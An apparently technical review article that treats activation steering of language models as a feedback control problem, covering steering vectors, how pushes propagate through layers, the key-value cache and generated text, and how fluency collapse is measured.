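# Activation steering during text generation as a feedback control problem

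## How steering works and what control theory adds

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights, by editing its activations while it runs. Activations are the vectors of numbers the model computes between the input text and the next word. Researchers use steering to make a model refuse more or less often, flatter users less, avoid toxic language or keep to a topic. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, subtracted a model's activations for the prompt "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

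A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and most steering methods repeat the edit at every token. Each steered token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. Control theory, the branch of engineering about guiding systems that change over time, has terms and theorems for such repeated inputs.

### How a transformer writes one token

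The models that researchers steer are almost all decoder-only transformers. Such a model turns each token of the text into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running total is the residual stream. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer on the residual stream hᵢ of token i as two additions (normalization steps left out):

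h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. For each token, the model multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For token i with query q, it gives each token j ≤ i a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is token j's key and d is the number of entries in a key. It then takes the weighted average of the values. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately.

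After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and runs the stack again. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives the example of a travel assistant whose reply, "I can do that. Morning or afternoon?", takes eleven passes.

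Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, its keys and values do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in the key-value cache, so each new pass processes only the newest token. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) steers models of up to 70 billion parameters by adding the vector during the ordinary pass, and the cache remains usable. But the cache also preserves the effects of steering, because an edit at one layer changes that token's keys and values in the layers above, and every later token can attend to them.

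### The steering vector

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. Researchers collect N texts that show the behavior and N that show its opposite, record the residual stream at one chosen layer for each text, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/N) Σ hᵢ⁻

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs of texts from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, "A" or "B". The activations are recorded at that letter, and subtracting one recording from the other cancels what the two have in common. Using hundreds of pairs gives a less noisy vector than the single pair Turner and colleagues used.

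*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the mean difference is the fixed vector that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. The paper also compares it with three alternatives on seven multiple-choice datasets and finds it the most accurate on every one. For corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), it reached 90 percent accuracy, against 82 percent for the best alternative. But the theorem is about average distances between activations, so it guarantees nothing about an individual text or about how a long answer will read after the vector has been added several hundred times.

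Steering itself is then one line. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behavior. Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers first scale v to length 1 and others keep its original length. Steering can make the text worse even at modest strengths. When Turner and colleagues added their "Love" minus "Hate" vector with a strength of 3 to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.127 to 0.101 on a standard set of prompts, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 16.0 to 20.4.

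Steering usually adds the vector at a single layer near the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger. There are many exceptions. Turner and colleagues also recommend middle layers, but their vector for weddings worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), steering at the middle layer had no effect on either of two small models, while steering at another layer, chosen beforehand using a diagnostic, redirected the output of both. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best region depends heavily on the concept. It can also depend on the input. *Where to Steer* (2026) gives a small constructed example in which two inputs must be steered at layer 1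 and two others at layer 2, and steering at the wrong layer pushes the model away from the target behavior.

Researchers also have to choose which token positions to steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs only after the prompt, at every position, and Im and Li describe steering all generated tokens as common practice. Zhu and Zhu steer only a short span starting at the last prompt token, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) directly modifies the key-value cache. Constant steering, which adds the same vector at the same strength at every generated token, is the baseline for nearly all the work on schedules and controllers.

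### The vocabulary of control

A heated room illustrates the terms. The room is the *system*. Its *state* is everything one would need to know now to predict its temperature later, including how warm the walls and the air are. Heat from an electric heater is the *input*, and a thermometer provides the *measurement*. The occupant wants 20 degrees, so 20 is the *setpoint*. If the thermometer shows 17, the *error* is 20 − 17 = 3 degrees.

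Suppose a thermostat supplies 400 watts of heat for each degree of error, the amount by which the room is below its target temperature. Its *gain* is 400 watts per degree, so an error of 3 degrees produces 1,200 watts. Engineers call this kind of thermostat a proportional controller. The room also has a gain, which is the number of degrees each additional watt eventually warms it.

The thermostat works in *closed loop* because the heat depends on the measured temperature, which in turn depends on the heat. A heater fixed at 1,200 watts works in *open loop*, giving the room the same heat on a freezing night as on a sunny afternoon.

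*Stability* means that bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations. If somebody opens the door of a heated room for a minute, the temperature dips and then recovers. Feedback does not guarantee stability. With a very high gain and a slow thermometer, the heater stays on too long, then off too long, and the temperature swings can widen. With the stuck switch, the room will settle at some temperature, though probably the wrong one. *Saturation* is the range in which a larger input produces little or no further change in the output. If an error of 5 degrees already drives the heater to its maximum of 2,000 watts, an error of 10 degrees brings no more heat.

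### Which kinds of steering are open loop

For steering, the system is the model as it generates text, and the input is whatever the method adds to the residual stream. The measurement is usually the alignment reading, which is the projection v·h of the current activation h onto a steering direction v of length 1. The state is the text so far and the key-value cache. The text alone is enough for an unsteered model because it determines the cache, but a cache that holds steered keys and values also depends on which tokens the method steered and how strongly.

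Constant steering is like the stuck switch. If three successive tokens have alignment readings of 1, 4 and 7, adding 3v raises them to 4, 7 and 10. The token that already expressed the behavior most strongly gets the same increase as the one that expressed it least. A controller with a setpoint of 6 that corrects the whole error would add 5 to the first reading, add 2 to the second and subtract 1 from the third.

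The same contrast appears in research on robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the term "open loop" for earlier work that set selected neurons to a constant value. It reports that such edits often spoil the robot's task because they do not adapt as the scene changes. The paper's alternative starts from an error measured in the physical world. For instance, when the goal is to make a robot arm lift higher, the target is twice the initial height and the error is the target minus the current height.

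Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one, although papers often list the two together. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the formula, here with v of length 1:

h ← h − v(v·h)

For the three readings above, removal subtracts 1, 4 and 7, leaving all three tokens at 0. Zhu and Zhu point out that removal is equivalent to ordinary addition with a coefficient that depends on the activation. In control terms, the alignment reading is the measurement, the setpoint is 0 and the gain is 1, so removal is a closed loop within one layer at one token. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing a single sentiment direction eliminated 76 percent of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the direction only at commas accounted for nearly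 half of that loss.

A fixed vector remains an open-loop input even though text generation is itself a loop. Every sampled token returns as input to the next pass, with or without steering, just as the walls of a room carry today's warmth into tomorrow. What constant steering lacks is a path from the state of the text back to the size of the push. (Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless class common steering methods, constant addition among them, as proportional controllers, because they count the averaged difference between two datasets as the error; that average dates from before the model starts writing.)

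### Four axes, and two kinds of feedback

Several processes in a transformer unfold step by step and are easy to confuse. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four, which they call axes. In the table, F is a full pass through the layers and D is the rule that picks the next token.

| Axis | What one step does | Update | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, within one pass | yₜ = weighted sum of values | The position that will produce "noon" draws mostly on "after" |
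| Depth | One layer revises the activations | hₗ = Bₗ(hₗ₋₁) | The prediction is still generic at layer 8 and has nearly become "noon" by layer 24 |
| Generation | One pass adds one token to the text | sₖ₊₁ = D(sₖ, F(sₖ)) | The reply grows by a token |
| Interaction | One full reply goes out and the world responds | cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ) | The user asks for a morning flight and a window seat |

The axes are nested. Each generation step requires a full pass through the model's layers, and each interaction step requires a complete reply. The name "token axis" can be misleading, because this axis covers attention among positions within one pass, while the generation axis covers the move from one generated token to the next.

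Amo Alonso and Pavone describe generation as a feedback loop and, in the same article, call ordinary token-by-token decoding an "open-loop" controller. Both descriptions are right, because the output returns as input but nothing compares the growing text with a goal and corrects it.

The most important distinction for steering is whether feedback runs from layer to layer or from token to token. Layer-to-layer feedback happens while the model computes a single token. A controller measures the activation at one layer and adjusts it there or at the next, until it reaches the last layer, after 32 steps in the smaller Llama 2 model. Token-to-token feedback uses measurements from earlier passes to decide how to steer the current one. The controller measures an adjustment's effect only after the model has run its remaining layers, randomly sampled a token, and begun a new pass with that token and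 an altered cache. This process can continue for thousands of steps.

PID Steering, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, accumulates errors across layers. In their equations, t stands for the layer number, not time. The controller in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) accumulates errors along the text instead. It has a setpoint for the alignment reading, and the further recent tokens have fallen short of it, the more likely the controller is to steer the current token. The strength of each push stays the same. Eshraghi and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and say they could be combined.

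Results about feedback across layers do not carry over to feedback across tokens, or vice versa. A layer controller might bring the measured alignment exactly to its setpoint in every pass, and the model could still start repeating one sentence indefinitely. A proof that errors shrink from layer to layer does not rule this out, because repetition develops across passes. A token controller can also be stable along the text while the layers above the edit cancel part of every edit.

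The case for using control theory rests partly on analogy. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) notes that both fields guide trajectories toward a desired outcome, rely on feedback, and seek robustness to disturbances. These parallels are reasons to try the tools of control theory, but its theorems apply only to a system whose response is described by an equation. For a language model, that equation is always a simplification, with constants that need to be measured.

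Much therefore depends on facts about steered models, including how far a push at one token carries into later ones and whether it fades or builds up. It also matters at what strength the text suffers fluency collapse, the breakdown into repetition, early stopping, endless output or incoherence, and whether the target behavior stops responding to stronger steering before that point. When a schedule, an adaptive strength or a feedback controller gives better text than constant steering, it could be because it corrects errors or only because it pushes less in total. Whether instability in the equations is the same thing as fluency collapse is a separate question.

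## How a push at one token affects later tokens

Under constant steering, whether the pushes fade, level off or build up depends on how each one reaches later tokens. Its effect can travel up through the remaining layers, through the key-value cache, or through the words the model goes on to write.

### Layers, cache and text

In a model with 32 layers, for example, a push αv added at layer 13 of token t stays in the residual stream through the last layer, because each layer only adds to the stream. Layers 14 to 32 compute their own additions from the altered stream, and these can strengthen the push or partly cancel it. This route through the layers ends at the probabilities for token t+1, within a single forward pass.

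Layers 14 to 32 also store altered keys and values for token t in the cache. If token t+50 gives token t an attention weight of 0.02 at layer 14, then 2 percent of the change in token t's value enters the weighted average that token t+50 receives. The change in token t's key can also raise or lower that weight. The cached entry stays the same as generation continues, so token t+1000 uses the same keys and values, though it divides its attention among more tokens.

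The architecture limits the effect an edit can have through the cache alone. Attention takes a weighted average of values, and the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing those values, so a thousand edited entries cannot add up to a thousand times the effect of one. The effect also cannot pass from token to token indefinitely, because each step must occur at a higher layer than the last. If a later token picks up the edit at layer 14, a token after that can pick up the altered result only at layer 15 or above, and no layers remain after 19 such steps.

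The text route has no such end. The model draws token t+1 at random from the altered probabilities. Suppose an unsteered model would continue "The food was" with "good" in 50 percent of draws, "fine" in 30 percent and "awful" in 20 percent, and a push toward negativity changes these shares to 30, 20 and 50. In 30 percent of runs, the push replaces "good" or "fine" with "awful", and the model goes on to write a different review. In the other 70 percent, the word can be the same as it would have been without the push, in which case this push has no effect through the text route.

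Each word the model generates enters the next pass at layer 1 and goes through every layer. For this reason, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes outputs and internal states as coupled over time. It found that certain generated phrases, such as ones about recalling something, coincided with shifts in the model's hidden states before the model had written the specifics. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's scheme, the layer route runs along the depth axis, the cache route along the token axis, and the text route along the generation axis.

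### Exposure bias

A push that changes the words can take the model into contexts its training hardly covered. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text, mostly written by people, from the tokens before it. This procedure is known as teacher forcing. If a prediction is wrong, the next one starts from the original text all the same. During generation nobody restores the text, and the model has to continue from whatever it has written. Exposure bias is this mismatch, which *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) writes as an inequality:

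p(yₜ | earlier tokens from the model) ≠ p(yₜ | earlier tokens from the data)

Errors may compound as a text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the best-known version of this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1−e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, that is 37 percent at 100 tokens and less than 1 percent at 500. But a transformer's errors are not independent, because it attends to its own earlier output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a text.

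Researchers can measure exposure bias when they train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", since the teacher supplies target probabilities for any context. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) took 1,000 examples with responses longer than 100 tokens and added up the divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions at each token, once with the reference text as context and once with the student's own text. The gap between the two totals widened with length. A constant excess of 0.05 per token would also widen the gap, from 5 after 100 tokens to 10 after 200, so the widening does not show that each token was worse than the one before. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a related metric, the student's total error on its own text minus the error it would make over the same length if the teacher had written the context.

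Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in open-ended generation, the setting of most steering experiments. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work that links exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, and other work that questions how large the effect is in open-ended generation.

Steering worsens the mismatch in two ways. It leads the model to write words it would rarely write otherwise, and it fills the cache with keys and values that the text alone would not produce. An unsteered model may also be continuing an odd sentence of its own, but its cache holds the keys and values that sentence normally produces.

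### A first-order model

Eshraghi and colleagues compress the whole process into one equation for the alignment reading s. Without its noise term, it is:

s(t+1) = φs(t) + (1−φ)β₀ + g·m(t)

Here β₀ is the level at which the reading settles without steering, and m(t) is 1 if token t gets a push and 0 otherwise. The constant g is the effect of one push on the next reading, and the persistence φ is the share of one token's reading that carries over to the next. Eshraghi and colleagues measure s in standard deviations from its typical value.

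The equation is easier to follow in terms of the shift d(t) = s(t) − β₀, the distance from the unsteered level. Subtracting β₀ from both sides gives:

d(t+1) = φd(t) + g·m(t)

Take φ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, values that make the arithmetic easy and do not come from measurements. A single push raises the next reading by 0.2, the one after it by 0.18 and the one after that by 0.162. Seven tokens later, less than half of the effect is left. Under constant steering, each new push lands on top of what remains of the earlier ones, so after n pushes the shift is:

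d = g(1 + φ + φ² + … + φⁿ⁻¹) = g(1 − φⁿ)/(1 − φ)

As n grows, φⁿ goes to zero and the shift approaches g/(1−φ). In the example, this limit is 0.2/0.1 = 2.0, ten times the effect of one push. The table gives the shift for φ = 0.9 and three other values of φ, all with g = 0.2.

| Pushes so far | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
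| 100 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 20 | 34 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 100 | 2,875 |
| Limit | 2.0 | 20 | none | none |

When φ is below 1, the shift always levels off. Doubling the push doubles the level it reaches but cannot make it grow without limit. At φ = 1, the effect of each push never fades, so the shift grows linearly, and above 1 it grows exponentially. These cases would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment, because the last three columns nearly agree after ten tokens.

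Runaway growth is also possible with φ below 1 if the response is nonlinear. Suppose, for illustration, that strongly aligned text reinforces itself, which adds a term 0.05d² to the right-hand side. With φ = 0.9 and constant steering, a push of g = 0.04 still settles, at a shift of about 0.55, but for any g above 0.05 the shift grows without limit. A slight increase in strength would then make a stable text unstable, which cannot happen in the linear equation.

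Eshraghi and colleagues assume that φ is at least 0 and less than 1, so the plateau under constant steering follows from their assumption and is not evidence about real models. They use the equation to analyze a controller and describe the result as a certificate for a linear approximation, not a guarantee about actual decoding.

The architecture also determines which routes φ and g can include. Eshraghi and colleagues take the reading at the layer they steer, just before adding the push. Edits at that layer change keys and values only in later layers, so the reading depends only on unedited parts of the cache. The reading at each token is therefore exactly what an unsteered model would give for the same text, and earlier pushes can affect it only by changing the words. In this setup, φ measures how much the text keeps its current character. The edited parts of the cache affect later readings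 indirectly, by influencing which word comes next. An edit three tokens back can influence that choice without affecting the current reading, and the first-order equation has no term for this kind of memory.

### The case for amplification

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, from July 2025, contends that per-step edits amplify. In its account, each edit spreads upward through the layers and forward into later tokens, so small changes compound into "oversteering" and damage the text. Its remedy is to intervene once. After the model has processed the prompt, the method adds vectors to the stored key and value of a single token, in every layer:

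K ← K + cᵏSᵏ and V ← V + cᵛSᵛ

The vectors Sᵏ and Sᵛ are mean differences between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps and prompts whose examples give only the answer. The coefficients cᵏ and cᵛ set their strength. No layer processes the stored entries again, so an edit in one layer cannot affect the edit in the next, but every later token can attend to all the edited entries.

The experiments compared cache steering with constant steering in six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on four question-answering benchmarks. Cache steering was more accurate in 19 of the 24 comparisons. On the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scored 79.3 percent with cache steering, 74.2 percent with constant steering and 74.3 percent with neither. On grade-school math, however, constant steering did better in three of the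 six models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the cache steering strength cᵏ between 0 and 0.4 made little difference to accuracy, whereas constant steering was sensitive to strength and layer.

Testing for amplification would require following the effect of a push from one token to the next, which none of these experiments does. Sensitivity to strength is weak evidence of amplification, because a push that is too strong can spoil each token separately without any build-up. The paper also reports a breakdown after a single cache edit, which was meant to make a 360-million-parameter model produce a strategy followed by a solution. Half of the sampled outputs repeated "Strategy:" in a loop. The paper's tentative explanation is that the edit was too strong.

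A single edit can have long-lasting effects. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, cache steering raised the average answer length from 122 tokens to 291. The edited cache may not have caused all of this increase directly. The steered answers printed in the paper open with phrases such as "To understand why", which make several sentences of explanation likely even with an unedited cache.

### Testing the cache directly

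Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, looked for accumulation in a method that shortens the written reasoning of Qwen3 models on math problems. The method discourages the model from doubting its work in paragraphs that begin with words such as "Wait". At paragraph breaks it adds a fixed direction N of length 1, scaled to the size of the current activation:

h ← h + α‖h‖N

The stability tests used α = 1, which makes each added vector as long as the activation it modifies. On the full GSM8K test set of grade-school math problems, a version of the method that starts after 256 tokens cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8 percent and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

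To test whether the effect changes over a long answer, Vitenko ran the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 120 questions, with about 36 pushes per answer, and counted how many paragraphs started with doubt.

| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

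The effect did not fade. These counts could not have revealed a growing effect, however, because steering had already removed practically all doubt from the first five paragraphs. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers and paragraph length stayed about the same, which is evidence against accumulating damage.

The other test isolated the cache's effect. Vitenko took 789 steered answers to hard questions, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each one through the model twice with identical words, once with the pushes at their original places and once without them. Vitenko then compared the probabilities that each token received in the two runs. About 1 percent of the tokens came immediately after a push, and their probabilities changed by a median factor of 793. The pushes could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median probability ratio between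 the two runs was 1.00, 99.1 percent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 tokens became more than ten times as probable.

This is the most direct measurement of the cache route, and it is evidence against stored edits building up by themselves. It does not show what happens under constant steering, which edits every generated token. VERS pushes only at paragraph breaks, which are 3 to 5 percent of tokens, so most of the cache entries that a later token attends to are unedited. Vitenko suggests that this sparse schedule may be why the edits do not add up, and cites Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

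The first-order model supports the same caution about the text route. With φ = 0.9 and one push every 25 tokens, only 7 percent of a push remains when the next one arrives, and repeated pushes peak 8 percent higher than a single one. The same push at every token would build up to ten times the size of a single push. Stable behavior in VERS therefore does not rule out substantial accumulation under constant steering.

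The test also leaves out the tokens where the cache might matter most. The model either starts a paragraph with "Wait" or doesn't, immediately after a push. The direct push and the stored edits both act at those tokens, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Swapping the text and the cache

Zhu and Zhu steer only a short opening span and leave open whether the effect persists in a latent state or in the generated words. An experiment can separate the two because the software can rebuild a cache from any text. Researchers would turn steering off and reprocess the text the model wrote under steering, which gives that text an ordinary cache. They could also turn steering on and process text from the unsteered model. Adding the two unmixed cases gives four combinations of text and cache.

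| | Cache built with steering | Cache built without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Text written with steering | Both routes | Text route only |
| Text written without steering | Cache route only | Neither |

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran all four combinations. Their steering vector was the difference between passages about good and bad psychological states. In each session, a model visited two "zones" with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a short description on every visit. They steered the model during its visits to one zone only, then switched steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. They measured the log probability of the steered zone minus that of the other zone.

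Steering affected the later choice through both the text and the cache. After positive steering, the models wrote more pleasant descriptions, and those words shifted the choice toward the steered zone even when the cache was rebuilt without steering. Keeping the original steered cache shifted the choice further. Steering only while building the cache, with descriptions written by the unsteered model, had an effect about as large as this extra shift. In one such session, the steered cache raised the log difference from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplies the odds by almost six. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. Berg and Kaiser found both effects in five of the seven models they tested, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

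In follow-up experiments, applying the vector more times had a larger effect, but a fixed total strength tended to work better in one exposure than spread over several. This is evidence against stored edits compounding from one exposure to the next. The effect was also nearly absent in a base model and appeared mainly during preference training, in which developers train a model toward responses that raters prefer. How much steering affects later tokens through the cache therefore depends partly on training and can differ between models with the same architecture.

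An experiment on whether models can detect steering also used the cache-only combination. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model toward a concept such as bread or death while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. With a plain question, steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, steering raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Signs of the injection were much clearer in readouts from the middle layers than in the answer, and the last two or three layers weakened them.

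These results are consistent with the tiny average effect in VERS. Vitenko measured nearly two million tokens of ordinary mathematical reasoning, most of which had little to do with the stored edits. Berg and Kaiser, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, asked questions whose answers depended on what they had edited. A cached edit can leave almost every next word unchanged but still change an occasional one, after which it affects later tokens mainly through the changed text.

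Off-topic text produced by steering can also lead a model to return to the question it was asked. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward irrelevant topics at every generated token. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model steered toward body positions answered a question about probability with remarks on standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, although the steering continued. The model restarted and improved its answer this way in 3.8 percent of its responses.

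To isolate the effect of the generated text, McKenzie and colleagues collected such responses and gave their opening passages to the same model without steering. The model openly restarted its answer in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of these restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and about 50 percent of these restarts improved the answer. The off-topic text was thus enough to trigger corrections, while continued steering made them rarer and less likely to improve the answer. These figures exclude cases where the model returned to the topic without announcing it.

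McKenzie and colleagues also tested how much recent on-topic text helps a model stay on topic while it is still being steered. They scored continuations for relevance in 447 of these episodes. The steered continuation scored 8.7 with no text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage by the unsteered model, while the text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. In the first-order model, a recovery is a reading that falls while m(t) stays at 1. If φ and g are constant, such a fall can only be noise in the equation, so the recoveries are a sign that the response depends on the content of the text.

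None of these swap experiments measured fluency. Berg and Kaiser kept the strength low enough for coherent text and measured one choice, while McKenzie and colleagues scored relevance. To study fluency collapse, researchers could take texts written under constant steering and cut them off shortly before they break down. One copy of each text would keep its steered cache, and the other would get a cache rebuilt without steering. The model would continue both copies for several hundred tokens under the same push. If both copies collapsed equally often, the words and the new pushes would be enough to cause the breakdown. If the copies with rebuilt caches collapsed less often, the edits stored in the cache before the cut would be part of the cause.

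## What fluency collapse looks like and when it starts

The four forms of fluency collapse (repetition, early stopping, endless output and incoherence) overlap. For example, a model stuck repeating itself often keeps generating text until the software cuts it off. Researchers test for these forms in different ways, so an output that counts as collapsed in one paper may pass in another.

### Criteria for each kind of collapse

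Repetition is the easiest failure to detect, because software can compare the text with itself. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, count a loop when a span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which steers command-line AI agents, uses a language model to look for loops instead. There, three occurrences of a sentence or phrase are enough, even with minor changes of wording. A ten-token sentence that appears four times is a loop by the second definition but not by the first.

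Truncation means the text breaks off. A model ends its text by generating a special end token, and steering can change that token's probability. *Agent MechSuits* counts a truncation when an agent's output stops mid-sentence and no later step produces a complete one. Short answers that end properly do not count. Researchers must also rule out the experiment's length limit as the cause, since it can also stop text mid-sentence.

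In the opposite failure, the model never produces the end token. Detecting this requires a generous length limit. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limited each response to 2,056 tokens, reran those that reached the limit with 4,096, and counted the ones that still had not finished. This test does not distinguish a loop from an answer that keeps adding new material.

Incoherence has no such formal mark. As a proxy, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, call an output degenerate if software finds no verb in it, or if its phrases repeat too much or vary too little. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for relevance to the question. *Agent MechSuits* leaves incoherence out of its definition of collapse, so an agent that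 contradicts itself in complete sentences does not count as collapsed.

### Why perplexity can miss repetition

Many steering papers check fluency with perplexity. An evaluating model reads the finished text and assigns each token xᵢ a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Suppose the evaluating model gives each of the first ten tokens a probability of 0.05. If every later token also gets 0.05, the text's perplexity is 20. If the text instead repeats those ten tokens nine more times, and each repeated token gets a probability of 0.99, its perplexity is about 1.4. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, but the loop scores lower because its repeated tokens are easy to predict.

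*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity can misjudge fluency in real outputs. The study compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning by having four models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots. Each model had a base version and an instruction-tuned version (one trained to follow requests). A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while a fluent sentence about a rabbit that dreamed of the sun had 17.47. The short, grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and a language model's fluency grades was 0.

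Perplexity responds to some kinds of damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), perplexity and a coherence score worsened roughly together in Llama 3.1 8B, but the match was weaker in Qwen 2.5 7B. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity at every token while it followed ordinary instructions. Average perplexity rose from 23.0 to 48.6, and repetition also rose. Odd word choices raise perplexity and repetitive loops lower it, so the average can rise, fall or stay the same when both are present.

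Counting repeated phrases avoids this problem. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words, and rep-3 is usually the share of three-word sequences that have already occurred. The text "a carrot is a carrot is a carrot" has eight words, three of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.38. It has seven word pairs, three of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.43. Three of its six three-word sequences are repeats, so its rep-3 is 0.5. In Eshraghi and colleagues' experiment, steering every token lowered distinct-2 from 0.91 to 0.62 and raised rep-3 from 0.01 to 0.12. Macocco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the type-token ratio and graded fluency, the highest among their measures that take little compute.

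These counts have limits too. A reply of five different words gets a perfect score even if it breaks off in mid-sentence. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so the texts being compared should be the same length. The counts also don't detect similarity between separate texts. Klerings and colleagues used three different wordings to ask Llama 3.1 8B for a random sentence while steering it toward the present tense. All three answers began "I am a 25-year-old". Macocco and colleagues measure this kind of repetition separately, using the average similarity in meaning between a model's outputs.

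Model judges can assess coherence and relevance, which phrase counts don't measure. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge by grading 1,200 outputs themselves on the same scale of 0 to 2. For fluency, the judge's grade matched the human one in 1,004 of 1,188 cases. But what a judge detects depends on its instructions. Macocco and colleagues told theirs to ignore completeness, so it would not penalize truncation. They also listed repetition as a reason for the lowest grade, so part of the correlation between the judge's grades and the type-token ratio results from the instructions.

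Capability benchmarks detect collapse poorly. In *Steering at the Source*, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed as steering grew stronger. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, which is too short to contain a repetitive loop. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, did not detect the early stages of the breakdown in coherence.

### Strength, behavior and direction

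In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used mean-difference vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, at strengths from −5 to 5. In every model, strengths above 2 or below −2 substantially damaged the summaries.

The damage came in two stages as the steering strength increased. The models first produced invented facts that fit the vector, then repeated strings of words associated with it. These stages come from comparing texts generated at different strengths, so they don't show whether a single summary starts well and then deteriorates. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

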